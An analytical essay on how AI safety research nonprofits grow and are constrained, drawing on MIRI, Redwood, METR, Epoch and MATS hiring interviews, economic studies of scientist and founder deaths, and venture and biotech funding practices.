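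In the model, freedom has a narrower advantage than this suggests. Suppose a free researcher costs $200,000 a year, a directed one wants 25% more, and researchers left alone would choose the useful approach 90% of the time. Then $z$ is $500,000, and freedom is the best option when a researcher's expected contribution $p\Pi$ is between about $222,000 and $500,000. Below that range the work isn't worth its cost, and above it direction is better. If researchers would choose the useful approach only half the time, $z$ falls to $100,000, and freedom beats direction only for research that isn't worth its cost either way. With a 25% difference in pay, researchers have to choose the useful approach more than 80% of the time for freedom ever to be the best option.

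That percentage is realistic for biology. Scott Stern compared job offers to new biology PhDs and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20% to 30% less. Aghion and colleagues think this estimate understates the advantage of freedom, because it misses scientists who would refuse a company job at any salary, and because companies also have to pay supervisors. In an extended version of the model, the alternative approach sometimes opens a whole new line of research. The gains from directing scientists then have to outweigh the loss of those new lines as well, so freedom stays better for longer.

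AI safety nonprofits only partly fit the model's assumptions. Their researchers often earn less than an AI company would pay them, but many accept this because they care about the risks, so the pay gap doesn't measure how much they value freedom.

The model also assumes that a manager who studies the project can tell which approach is practical. In a preparadigmatic field this may be false. If managers pick the practical approach 60% of the time and researchers left alone pick it 70% of the time, directing the researchers is worse, however valuable success would be. Aghion and colleagues allow for managers who have to spend effort to become informed, and the more effort this takes, the more often managers leave scientists alone. But they don't consider a manager who studies the project carefully and still gets it wrong.

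Scientists in the model also tend to like the same work. Ryan Greenblatt, a senior researcher at Redwood, similarly complains that interpretability researchers often study whatever is easiest to explain. But if researchers sincerely disagree about agendas, those free to choose their own projects will spread over several approaches, which is useful when nobody knows which one will work.

Finally, Aghion and colleagues suspect that nonprofit administrators interfere less because their pay does not depend on profit. But some AI safety nonprofits direct their staff much as a company would. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) chose its main research directions in 2017, and Redwood's leaders moved people between projects. Researchers at such nonprofits may get a nonprofit salary without a university scientist's freedom.

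The model also has no deadline. A researcher who expects dangerous AI within a few years will put less value on a new line of research that needs ten. The argument for research freedom is strongest in theoretical work and exploratory interpretability, where leaders have the least claim to know better than researchers, and weakest in evaluation, where the task is often clear and a developer or government is waiting for the result.

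### What it cost MIRI and Redwood to change direction

Leaders who direct research will sometimes choose wrongly and then have to move people. In the earlier example, four research leads have three lead-years a year to supervise 20 other researchers. Suppose someone who moves to a new agenda needs as much supervision as a newcomer, 0.2 lead-years instead of 0.1. Moving all 20 at once would take four lead-years. The leads could move ten in a year, but they would have no time left to train new hires, so the organisation couldn't grow that year. If it had hired quickly and the same leads supervised 28 other researchers, it could move only two in a year, whereas four leads with nobody to supervise could all switch at once.

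MIRI (2017) said it could expand its research team quickly if it found suitable people. It particularly wanted software engineers, to try out ideas in code alongside its older theoretical work. It aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years, and nearly did. By the end of 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February, which would bring the research team to 20.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". The project had sought new foundations for building AI that would be easier to align than systems trained by today's methods. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to continue. Soares was uncertain whether the problem was too hard, the theory was flawed, or MIRI had carried out the project badly, so after three years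 the leaders did not know which mistake to avoid next time. They also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon they expected very powerful AI to arrive.

Some researchers left because the new direction didn't suit their skills. Others tried to rescue the old work or explored something else. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, partly on moving staff during the pandemic. It held no formal fundraiser that winter because donors had already given generously and it wanted to wait until its plans were firmer. A change of direction can interrupt fundraising as well as hiring.

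MIRI took longer to find a replacement, spending 2021 and 2022 looking for more promising plans while supporting some of its older research on a smaller scale. In 2023 it turned to persuading governments to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. Malo (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably come before research. One reader welcomed the change but asked whether staff hired for technical ability could do this work. If they couldn't, much of what MIRI had gained by growing would be of little use to the new strategy.

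Redwood Research changed direction sooner. In October 2021 it had ten staff and wanted to grow into a laboratory that did a large amount of practical alignment research. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists grants to it from Open Philanthropy of $9.4 million in 2021 and $10.7 million in 2022, and $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, and Greenblatt say they then worked for a time, without success, on theory about training models to resist attacks. They say Redwood also put much of its effort into interpretability.

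In late 2022 they changed their minds because of their own tests. Redwood had developed a method called causal scrubbing, which scores an explanation of a model's behaviour by swapping out the parts of the computation that should not matter if the explanation is right, then checking how much of the behaviour survives. Explanations that researchers had published over the years scored poorly. Greenblatt had meanwhile studied how small language models choose between "is" and "was", and found a set of rules too complicated to write down simply. Redwood never published most of that work, and he thinks he spent too long building tools for it.

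Shlegeris now says that Redwood should not have done interpretability at all, and should have thought harder about how AI would develop and what a plan for safety would need. Redwood moved to AI control, its current work on how to safely use AI systems that cannot be trusted. Open Philanthropy's grants fell to $5.3 million in 2023, and Redwood shrank. After its first control paper, the leaders seriously considered closing Redwood and joining AI companies, and some staff asked how secure their jobs were. The large grant recommended for Redwood in 2026 came after it had settled on control, so its early growth did not lead steadily to its present size.

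Redwood took about 18 months from its founding to conclude that its approach was wrong, while MIRI took about three years. Redwood was smaller at the start, which fits the idea that headcount slows a change of direction. But Redwood also had a test that scored its explanations, and MIRI's theoretical work had nothing as clear. MIRI credits the way its staff lived and worked during the pandemic, when many researchers moved into shared houses in the countryside and felt that they noticed problems and changed course faster there. We can't tell from two organisations which of these mattered most, but both histories suggest that a cheap early test of an agenda is more valuable than early hiring.

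### Expanding an organisation or founding a new one

Projects that need little from each other could also belong to different organisations. Marius Hobbhahn argued in 2023 that AI safety needed more organisations. He had recently founded one, the evaluation group Apollo Research, and admitted this made him biased. He thought two to 20 times as many people could do useful work as existing organisations had places for, depending on the standard used. He called this an intuition, based on his own hiring and on the people he saw others reject.

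He also argued that if alignment is about as hard as building the first atomic bombs or landing on the Moon, the field might need a thousand times as many people, and that short timelines would mean growing tenfold every two years. The organisation in the earlier example, growing 25% a year, would take about ten years to grow tenfold. To do it in two, it would have to more than triple each year, which Penrose's argument makes very unlikely. But the comparison exaggerates the need for researchers, because most people on those projects worked in construction and operations.

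Hobbhahn thought little would be lost if a new organisation failed. Its staff could take what they had learned to another one, and many of them would otherwise have had no place in the field. He suggested that funders give each group of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 for a year. A group could start by repeating or extending other people's research and find its own agenda later. A small team that chose a wrong direction would lose only a year. But new groups need capable leaders, and may take them from organisations that also need them.

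In a reply to Hobbhahn, Magdalena Wache said she had once thought it better to expand existing organisations, because they already had managers and support staff and more people could work together. After talking to people at several of them, she decided that growing is harder than it looks. Larger organisations are more difficult to coordinate and slower to change direction, and their projects share a reputation, so one bad project can damage the others. The risk to reputation applies even to teams that never talk to each other. She added that companies seem to face similar problems, since they often push people to work longer hours instead of hiring more.

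METR's history combines the two routes. It began in 2022 as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, whose other researchers work on theory, and became a separate nonprofit at the end of 2023. While it was new, the team could use an existing organisation's legal and administrative structure. After it left, it could hire, raise money and deal with AI companies without fitting a theory group's priorities. The two groups of researchers have little to learn from each other day to day, so the split probably didn't lose much useful collaboration.

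Many founders have chosen a narrow agenda of their own. *A genealogy of AI safety* records 24 new organisations in 2024, several of them with one to five people, including groups devoted to interpretability, AI security or monitoring models' written reasoning. It records seven in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, which suggests that its recent data are incomplete and that the fall may not be real. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the organisations' research. But it fits a field that handles disagreement partly by dividing into separate organisations, so that the field can grow faster than any one of them.

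### Large directed programmes

The opposing view is that AI safety needs large programmes with a clear purpose. *Industrializing a small field*, a post from August 2026, takes American research in the Second World War as its model. In 1941 British scientists worked out that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons, but the head of the American uranium committee put their report in his safe. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States and pressed people until they paid attention. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led American wartime research, obtained money and authority from President Roosevelt and recruited a few senior academics, who brought in many of the other researchers.

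The post argues that AI safety funders wait for applications when they should approach people. For example, researchers in verification, which means checking whether a country or company is keeping an agreement about AI, use an idea from cryptography about opponents who cheat only if they expect not to be caught. The post reports no public sign that a safety funder had offered the idea's two inventors money to continue. The proposal goes further than grantmakers seeking founders, because it aims to get whole computer science groups to change their subject.

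Recruiting a whole group partly avoids Penrose's limit, because its members already have a leader and know how to work together. The group would still have to learn the problem. A professor who wants the grant may also relabel old work without changing it much.

The wartime programme could grow fast because its task had become definite. Once physicists knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, engineers could plan plants to produce it. They still disagreed about the best production method, so the programme built several kinds of plant at once and accepted that some might fail. Anyone could also tell whether the bomb worked. Theoretical alignment has no such estimate or test, and a large programme would hire many people to follow a direction that its leaders might abandon three years later, as MIRI's did. Verification suits the wartime model better because researchers can borrow settled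 methods from cryptography. The British government's Alignment Project already funds several cryptographers, although the post lists only one of its grants as explicitly for verification.

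## How much depends on a few research leads?

Whether an organisation grows, splits or joins a large programme, it needs people who can choose projects and supervise others. The organisation in the earlier example could grow by 25% a year to any size because its number of research leads grew at the same rate as its other staff. If it couldn't find or train more leads, it would have a maximum size under the same assumptions.

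### Four leads and no more

In the first year, the four leads again have one lead-year free for new hires. In the second year, 25 researchers take up 2.5 of the three lead-years available for other people, which leaves half a lead-year, enough for only half as many new hires.

| Year | Researchers at start | Lead-years free | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 27.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
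| 4 | 28.75 | 0.125 | 0.6 |

Each year the organisation covers half of the remaining distance to 30 researchers. It can't get past 30, because supervising that many takes all three lead-years. With $L$ leads who each keep a quarter of their time for their own research, the ceiling is

$$\frac{0.75\,L}{0.1} = 7.5\,L$$

Penrose's limit on the rate of growth has become a limit on size, even though each researcher needs no more supervision than before. More money or more applicants would not raise this limit.

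If one lead leaves, the ceiling drops from 30 to 22.5 researchers. The loss matters more the closer the organisation is to its ceiling. With 20 researchers, the three remaining leads have a quarter of a lead-year free, so they can take on one or two people that year, where four leads could have taken on five. Losing a quarter of the leads cuts hiring by three-quarters because the existing staff still need supervision. With 30 researchers, the three leads would have to give up all their own research to supervise the people they have.

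Ordinary turnover also reduces how many researchers the leads can supervise, because newcomers need twice as much supervision in their first year. If a fifth of the researchers leave and are replaced each year, four leads can supervise only 25.

### How hard would it have to be to train a lead?

An organisation would be stuck with four leads only if three things were true of research judgement. Experienced people from other fields would have to lack it, since otherwise the nonprofit could hire them. The nonprofit's own researchers would have to acquire it slowly or not at all. And their managers would have to be unable to tell early on which researchers would acquire it, since otherwise they could concentrate their teaching on those few.

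Researchers plausibly learn slowly where feedback is slow. They develop judgement by choosing projects and finding out whether the choices were good. Redwood needed about 18 months to conclude that its first approach was wrong, and MIRI about three years. Someone who gets one such lesson every two years will have had five in a decade. In capability evaluation, a test can show within days that an idea was poor, so people should learn faster there. If this is right, leads are harder to train in theoretical alignment than in evaluation.

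There is at least one encouraging case. Redwood Research hired Ryan Greenblatt in December 2021, when he had a bachelor's degree and a background in software engineering, machine learning and trading, and he became its chief scientist within five years. But nobody has counted the people who joined similar organisations at the same time and never became leads.

That failure rate matters because existing leads pay for it with their time. Suppose a trainee takes an extra 0.1 lead-year a year for four years, and one trainee in three becomes a lead. Each new lead then costs 1.2 lead-years. Call this cost $c$. If the organisation keeps one lead for every five other researchers, each lead has a quarter of a year free. Growing at rate $g$ uses $g$ of a lead-year per lead on newcomers and $cg$ on training new leads, so

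$$g = \frac{0.25}{1 + c}$$

If every trainee succeeded, $c$ would be 0.4 and the organisation could grow by about 18% a year. If one in three succeeded, it could grow by 11%, and if one in ten did, by 5%. The fixed ceiling of 30 is the extreme case, in which no trainee becomes a lead.

Departures have a large effect in this calculation, because leads have to train replacements before they can train anyone extra. If a share $x$ of the leads leaves each year, growth falls to

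$$g = \frac{0.25 - cx}{1 + c}$$

With $c$ at 1.2, growth drops from 11% to about 6% if one lead in ten leaves each year, and stops if about 21% leave each year. An organisation with four leads would reach that rate if five left over six years.

Sharing supervision between research leads and research managers would help. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts on hiring in the field, lists research managers among the hardest senior people to find, but adds that a great research manager need not be a great researcher. If managers took on half the supervision of established staff, each researcher would need only 0.05 of a lead-year and the ceiling would double to 60. This works for planning, feedback on drafts and keeping projects on time, but less well for deciding whether a project is still worth doing, which takes up more of the supervision when people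 disagree about research direction.

### What hiring managers told MATS

The most direct evidence on whether AI safety organisations are in this position comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme. In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical research. They described a shortage of senior people who can supervise. Even with money available, each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before the quality of mentoring falls. Organisations therefore hire very selectively and prefer people who can work with little supervision from the start.

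How they chose people fits this account. They most trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or an endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They gave less weight to credentials, interviews and even publications, because a bad hire takes up supervision time they can't spare. Ordinary academic references were nearly useless, because professors praise all their students.

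The interviewees also found judgement hard to observe. They used the term "research taste" for the ability to spot promising directions, keep a project to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. The report calls it perhaps the hardest skill to develop. A three-month fellowship is often too short to separate people who can work independently from those who do well only under close supervision. Some organisations still wanted shorter trials of about four weeks, so they could screen four or five times as many candidates. Such a trial might show whether someone fits in, but it would be even less likely to show whether they can work independently.

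Trials also use the leads' time, which they are meant to save. If a person on trial needs as much supervision as a newcomer, a four-week trial takes about 0.015 of a lead-year. An organisation that tries out ten people for each one it hires uses 0.15 of a lead-year on trials and 0.2 on supervising the new colleague. The four leads could then hire about three people in the first year instead of five.

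This is useful evidence of how managers see the problem, but it can't show how large the problem is. Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote the report, which presents impressions and gives few counts. Interviewees may also prefer to blame slow hiring on a shortage of supervisors when part of the reason is their own caution. Some of the larger organisations said they could supervise more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them hiring. MATS did not formally check how well its similar 2024 report had predicted hiring needs, although Teichman thought it got the general direction right.

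### Too many fellows for the available supervision?

Meanwhile, the supply of junior researchers is large. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to unpublished research by the paper's author.

In the example, four leads have time for five hires a year, or 1.25 each. At that rate, hiring all the year's fellows would require 1,600 to 2,000 leads, which is more people than Abramovitch estimates work in the whole field. That estimate is probably too low, and many fellows will join AI companies, work for governments or return to university. Even if only a quarter of them looked for jobs at safety nonprofits, though, hiring them would require 400 to 500 leads with time for new hires.

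Fellowships also take up supervision time. If each lasts three months and a fellow needs help at the same rate as a newcomer, this year's fellows use 100 to 125 lead-years before anyone hires them permanently. Some of that time comes from mentors whom nonprofits also need for their own staff. A fellowship is still a reasonable use of their time if it prevents bad hires or produces future leads.

The review reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. A shortage of mentors doesn't fully explain this, because programmes with thousands of applicants would fill every place if mentoring were the only limit. Selectors may be setting the bar too high, or most applicants may be unsuitable. The review points to hurried selection, since staff with thousands of applications can give each one very little time. Even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately.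 So the field may be rejecting some future leads before any current lead has spent time on them.

We also know little about what happens to fellows afterwards. Most MATS alumni stay in AI safety, but the review's author warns that MATS is prestigious and may place its people better than other programmes do. The more useful figure for the size limit would be how many fellows are supervising others five years later, but nobody has published it.

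### When a star scientist dies

Nobody has measured what a safety nonprofit loses when a lead leaves. Economists have measured related losses by studying sudden deaths, which seldom have anything to do with how the work was going. Resignations are harder to interpret because people often resign when an organisation is already in trouble, so a later decline may have begun before they left.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still doing research. The scientists had an average of 47 coauthors each on the faculties of American medical schools. The study matched these coauthors with similar coauthors of stars who were still alive. After the death, coauthors' output of papers, weighted by how often the journal is cited, fell by 5% to 8%. The drop grew over the first few years and showed no sign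 of recovery.

The average coauthor lost a few per cent of their output. If all 47 were equally productive, their combined loss would equal the output of two to four of them, on top of the star's own lost work. The size of the loss depended on ideas more than on contacts. Coauthors closest to the star in research topic lost 12.2% of their output. Those who worked at the star's institution, or whose star had ties to the NIH's review panels, lost no more than others.

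The loss may well be larger at a safety nonprofit. The coauthors in the study had their own laboratories and grants and could choose their own projects, so they were less dependent than junior staff whose lead chooses their projects. Such staff are also younger, and the effect was stronger for younger coauthors and disappeared among those more than 25 years into their careers. Azoulay and colleagues stress that they studied spillovers between established scientists, so their figures don't measure the loss of a mentor.

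Losing a leading scientist can reduce colleagues' output but benefit the field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined the subfields of 452 star scientists who died while still active. After a star's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. Within five years, these extra papers had made up for the decline. Most of the scientists who wrote them were new to the subfield, drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers.

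Outsiders came in mainly after the most accomplished stars died. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on NIH review panels and another three had edited journals, so most had no formal power to keep rivals out. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. A few prominent people in AI safety could also discourage rival agendas without intending to, and if so, the field could benefit when an organisation loses one of them as a lead. But the study warns against applying its results to fields with a different structure. American medical schools have more than 200,000 faculty who could move into a neighbouring subject, while AI safety has far fewer people to fill a gap.

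### When a founder dies

A research lead who also founded the organisation, raises its money and represents it in public is more like an entrepreneur than a coauthor. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) studied companies founded in Norway between 1999 and 2007. In 205 of them, the founder, who initially owned more than half the shares, died before the end of 2010. These companies were about 25% less likely to survive and twice as likely to go bankrupt as similar companies whose founders lived. Sales fell sharply and employment fell less, with no sign of recovery four or five years later.

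A founder's death did more damage in industries that spend more on research, which is a reason to take the finding seriously for a research organisation. The damage was smaller once a company was more than seven years old, so a young organisation like Apollo Research would be more exposed than an older one like MIRI. The deaths of chief executives who weren't founders did much less harm, which suggests that losing the founder mattered more than the disruption of changing leaders.

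Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, repeated the analysis with nearly 1,500 founder deaths. In small start-ups, the founder's death mainly made the company less likely to survive. In larger ones, it mainly reduced growth, and sales were about 60% lower on average.

These results may not apply to organisations as large as the one in the example. In the 2015 paper, the second-largest fifth of companies had five to eight employees, so a nonprofit with 24 people would have been in the largest fifth. The paper found no effect in that group, possibly because the companies varied too much for the data to reveal one. Even the "larger" start-ups in the 2022 paper may have been smaller than many safety nonprofits.

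| Who died | What changed afterwards | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Star scientist | each coauthor's weighted output | 5% to 8% lower |
| Star scientist | the same, for coauthors closest in topic | 12.2% lower |
| Star scientist | collaborators' papers in the star's subfield | 20.7% lower |
| Star scientist | other people's papers in that subfield | 8.6% higher |
| Majority founder | company's chance of survival | about 25% lower |
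| Founder of a larger start-up | company's sales | about 60% lower |

These figures are only roughly comparable because they measure different things. The publication figures are averages across scientists who kept their jobs, whereas a company's sales can fall to zero if it closes. Collaborators may have written fewer papers in the star's subfield because they moved to another subject, so the 20.7% may overstate the fall in their total output. A founder's death also removes an owner and often the person whom customers and lenders trusted. A nonprofit has no owner to lose, and its grants may continue under somebody else.

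Losing a research lead probably does more damage than losing a coauthor and less than losing a founder. Staff who depend on a lead for projects and supervision would probably lose more than the 12% that close coauthors lost. A loss as large as 60% seems likely only if the lead is also the person the funders are backing. Unlike someone who dies, a lead who resigns can hand over their projects and answer questions afterwards, but can also recruit former colleagues.

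### Why leads move

In April 2025, three people from Epoch AI announced a new company. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that it would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems, aiming for "the full automation of the economy". Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch in 2022. Fortune reported that Matthew Barnett had already left and that the other two would stay for "another month or so". That is enough time to hand over files and introduce a successor, but far too little to train a new lead.

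Many people in AI safety criticised the three for speeding up the technology they had been paid to study. Epoch's director, another co-founder, responded that his staff held a range of views about AI risk and that he had become more sceptical of it himself. Ouchi's idea of control by shared values applies only weakly to such an organisation, because staff who work well together and agree about how to measure AI progress may still leave when they disagree about what to do with the results.

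Epoch kept growing after the departures. Coefficient Giving made it a general grant in the same month as the announcement and recommended a much larger sum in 2026. Losing a co-founder therefore did much less visible harm than the Norwegian averages would suggest, although the grants don't show whether Epoch's research suffered. Another founder stayed in charge, and much of Epoch's work is collecting data by methods that other people can learn.

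A researcher who had worked on METR's best-known measurement, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, left for OpenAI in 2026 after less than two years. He wanted to estimate how fast AI might speed up its own development, and thought OpenAI's internal data would help him do this better. He wrote that money was not the largest factor. He also thought that METR badly needed more people and was a better place than OpenAI for the average research engineer. If access to data was the main attraction, higher pay alone would not have kept him. METR has money to hire replacements, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive still has trouble hiring enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

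Another researcher, who had moved from Redwood to Anthropic, judged a year later that his output had been fairly low, largely because he hadn't found projects with good enough core ideas. He planned to stay at Anthropic but work more closely with Greenblatt and Shlegeris at Redwood. This resembles the finding about star scientists, whose influence on colleagues depended on working on the same topics and hardly at all on working in the same building. A lead who changes employer can keep supplying ideas to former colleagues, if the new employer allows it, but will have much less time to supervise them.

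When a lead leaves a nonprofit, the effect on the field depends on where they go. In the fixed-lead model, a lead who moves from one safety nonprofit to another lowers the first one's ceiling by 7.5 researchers and raises the second one's by the same number. A lead who founds a company to automate ordinary work takes that capacity out of the field. A lead who joins an AI company's safety team keeps working on safety, but many of the people they supervise will work under the company's priorities.

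### AI agents and the leads' time

If AI agents can do the work of junior researchers, an organisation may not need many juniors, and its leads could direct agents instead of spending years training people. The managers MATS interviewed were less optimistic. Some teams at AI companies told Teichman that the way they worked had completely changed in three years. But senior engineers got much more out of the tools than junior ones, because they noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told the agent how to fix it. Juniors often accepted the code, and somebody then had to rewrite it.

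The effect of agents on the size limit depends on how much checking their work needs. Suppose agents double each researcher's output but raise the supervision each researcher needs from 0.1 to 0.15 lead-year, because there is more work to check. The ceiling drops from 30 researchers to 20, so the organisation in the example has to stop hiring, but its 20 researchers now do the work of 40. If supervision rises to 0.25 lead-year, the four leads can manage only 12 researchers, who do the work of 24, less than the 30 researchers they could supervise without agents would produce. An organisation at its ceiling gains only if output per researcher grows by a larger proportion than the supervision each researcher needs. Headcount also becomes a poor measure of size, since an organisation may shrink while producing more.

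Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes METR's investigation of how much AI systems were speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It concluded that AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would prevent more. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't see whether METR considered senior researchers' time or what it found.

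A safety nonprofit will probably gain less, at least in its less settled work. Researchers trying to make a model more capable can let an agent try many changes and keep whichever raises the score. Researchers looking for a definition of a trustworthy AI system have no such score, so they must read and judge what the agent produced. AI companies also have far more computing power for running agents. Evaluation is the area of safety research most likely to benefit soon, because an agent can build and run tests whose results a lead can check fairly quickly.

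The interviewees expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. At the time, most organisations still preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda. But most of the technical organisations expected people who can create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experiments. That would make leads even scarcer relative to the work they could direct.

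Replacing junior researchers with agents could also cut off the supply of new leads. People learn research judgement partly by doing junior work beside someone who has it. An organisation that made this change might produce more for several years, but it would have nobody in training when one of its four leads left. It could keep a few trainees even if agents did their tasks faster, and accept the slower work as part of training future leads. But each organisation would have a reason to leave the training to others, because a newly trained lead can take a job elsewhere.

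## Which parts of firm-growth theory still apply?

Like AI safety nonprofits, companies can struggle to replace the few people they depend on. Many companies also have no sales, receive money in lumps and argue about what to make. The differences between AI safety nonprofits and the firms in growth theory may therefore be exaggerated, because the comparison is between young research organisations and established manufacturers.

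Penrose's limit on the rate of growth also doesn't depend on profit, since newcomers take up existing managers' time in any organisation. Fast growth strained even GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty and has no rival research agendas. In 2020, during the pandemic, its annual deliveries rose from about $40 million to about $250 million. Its chief executive has since written that many staff burned out and that he would not take some of the operational risks again. This is one manager's account, and some of the strain probably came from the emergency itself, but it fits Penrose's theory well.

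### Companies that have no sales yet

A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and hopes to sell them later at a much higher price. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts for 213 such investments in 119 companies, most made between 1996 and 1999. In 38.5% of the investments, the company had no revenue when it received the money.

Start-ups raise money in rounds, and the standard advice is to expect a new one every 18 to 24 months, about the length of many grants. *Time Between Startup Rounds Is Finally Trending Down* (Walker, 2026) uses data on 9,843 rounds from Carta, which keeps share records for start-ups. At the end of 2025, the median gap between the seed round, usually a company's first large one, and the next round, Series A, was 1.9 years.

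The table below combines medians from two other sets of Carta figures. The amounts come from Walker's *VC Startup Fundraising Benchmarks From 1000 Rounds* (2026), which covers software companies in the first half of 2026. The ages come from Carta's *VC-Backed Founders Are Signing Up for a Decade or More* and are for rounds in 2025.

| Round | Company's age | Amount raised | Valuation | Share of company sold |
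|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 1.3 years | $4.1 million | $24.3 million | 18% |
| Series A | 2.8 years | $14.4 million | $80 million | 18% |
| Series B | 4.7 years | $25 million | $191 million | 12% |

If each person costs $250,000 a year, as in the earlier example, a median seed round pays for about nine people for 1.9 years and a median Series A for about 30. One decision by investors can therefore give a start-up enough money to triple its staff. The start-up then has the same problem as a nonprofit with a large new grant, because nine people can't train 21 more at once.

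Venture money is also less certain than the 1.9-year figure suggests, because that figure counts only companies that reached Series A. Sierra Ventures' *Inception Investing in 2026 According to Data* (2026) reports that roughly 14% to 17% of companies reach Series A within 24 months of their seed round, down from about 30% in the boom years. The hypothetical nonprofit, with its 80% chance of renewal, was much more likely to get further funding.

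Founders leave companies too. *What Seed Looks Like Now*, a summary of Carta's data by the North Carolina entrepreneur-support organisation CED, reports that roughly a quarter of two-founder teams lose a founder by the fourth year. Companies can also spend years unsure what to make, and the start-ups in Lee and Kim's study typically waited years before expanding.

### Paying for research in stages

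Biotechnology companies are a closer comparison, because they often do research for years before they have anything to sell. Investors and partners therefore pay them in stages. For example, BioWorld (2026) reported in May that Latus Bio, which is developing gene therapies, had raised $97 million and expected it to last until the first clinical data from its two most advanced programmes. That round was large compared with the biotechnology median of $23.7 million in the first half of 2026, according to BioCentury's *Biotech drew more venture dollars in 1H26 as deal count stayed lean* (2026).

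Robinson and Stuart, in *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances*, examined 126 contracts that paid small companies to do early genomics research. Every contract divided the investment into stages. Drug companies buy licences in a similar way. They committed $252 billion to licensing deals in 2025 but paid only about 7% up front on average, according to BioSpace's *Early-Stage Biotechs Feel the Squeeze as Funding Favors Derisked Assets*. The rest usually depends on whether the drug passes its trials, wins approval or sells well.

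Staging makes risky research worth funding because it limits the cost of failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first trial costs $20 million and later development costs $80 million. The drug has a one-in-four chance of working, in which case it is worth $400 million. An investor who commits all the money at the start spends $100 million for an expected $100 million and gains nothing. An investor who waits for the trial result spends the $80 million only on a drug that works, and gains $60 million on average. In general, if the chance of success is $q$ and the later stage costs $b$, staging saves

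$$(1 - q)\,b$$

The formula assumes that the trial always gives the right answer. If the trial passes 80% of good drugs and 30% of bad ones, the average gain drops from $60 million to $26 million. If it passes good and bad drugs equally often, staging is no better than committing all the money at the start.

Funders can stage grants too, and Coefficient Giving probably does this with the $68 million it recommended for Epoch. In capability evaluation, a funder can check whether a test works before paying for more. Theoretical alignment has no equivalent of a drug trial, so the funder must rely on judgement at each stage. Staging therefore helps less when the research is less settled, in companies as well as nonprofits.

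Biotechnology funding also rises and falls sharply. Seed and Series A rounds raised $4.4 billion in the first half of 2026, 47% less than at the 2021 peak, according to BioCentury's *Seed and series A financing lagged biotech's broader recovery in 1H26* (2026). PitchBook (2025) noted that many young life-science companies were relying more on sources such as grants to reach early milestones. Some of the companies most similar to AI safety nonprofits are therefore partly grant-funded themselves.

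### What shares add

Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored companies more often in industries that spend more on research and own fewer physical assets. A safety funder who copied this would give short grants, which make jobs less secure. Start-ups can compensate staff for that risk with shares, which nonprofits don't have.

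An early employee who owns 0.5% of a company at the median seed valuation has a stake worth about $120,000 on paper. If the company then raises a median Series A, it sells 18% of itself, which reduces the employee's share to 0.41%, but at the new valuation of $80 million that share is worth about $330,000. Most companies don't get that far so quickly, and if a company fails, the investors normally get their money back before employees with ordinary shares receive anything. Still, the prospect of such a gain gives an employee a reason to accept a risky job, and a nonprofit can't offer it.

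Shares also discourage people from leaving. In 41% of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, founders earned their shares over time and lost any unearned shares if they left early. About 70% of the rounds included a noncompete clause, which temporarily barred founders from working for a competitor after they left. A nonprofit could also use noncompete clauses, but California, where Redwood is based, generally doesn't enforce them against employees.

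Each funding round also puts a price on the company, set by people who will lose money if they are wrong. By the end of 1999, a quarter of the companies in Kaplan and Stromberg's sample had gone public and another 13% had found a buyer, so their investors could compare their earlier judgement with what somebody else would pay. The price is an imperfect guide to which companies should grow, because it also follows market sentiment. For example, early biotechnology funding halved after 2021, even though half the science had not turned out to be wrong. But a funder can't sell a grant, so it doesn't get even an imperfect price.

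Investors can also replace managers. A company's board hires and dismisses its top managers, and Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors held a majority of board seats in 25% of rounds. Founders held a majority in 14%, and neither did in the rest. Some contracts gave investors extra seats if the company did badly, in which case investors would hold a majority in 36% of rounds. Penrose's theory covers only firms with competent management, and venture investors can supply it when it is missing.

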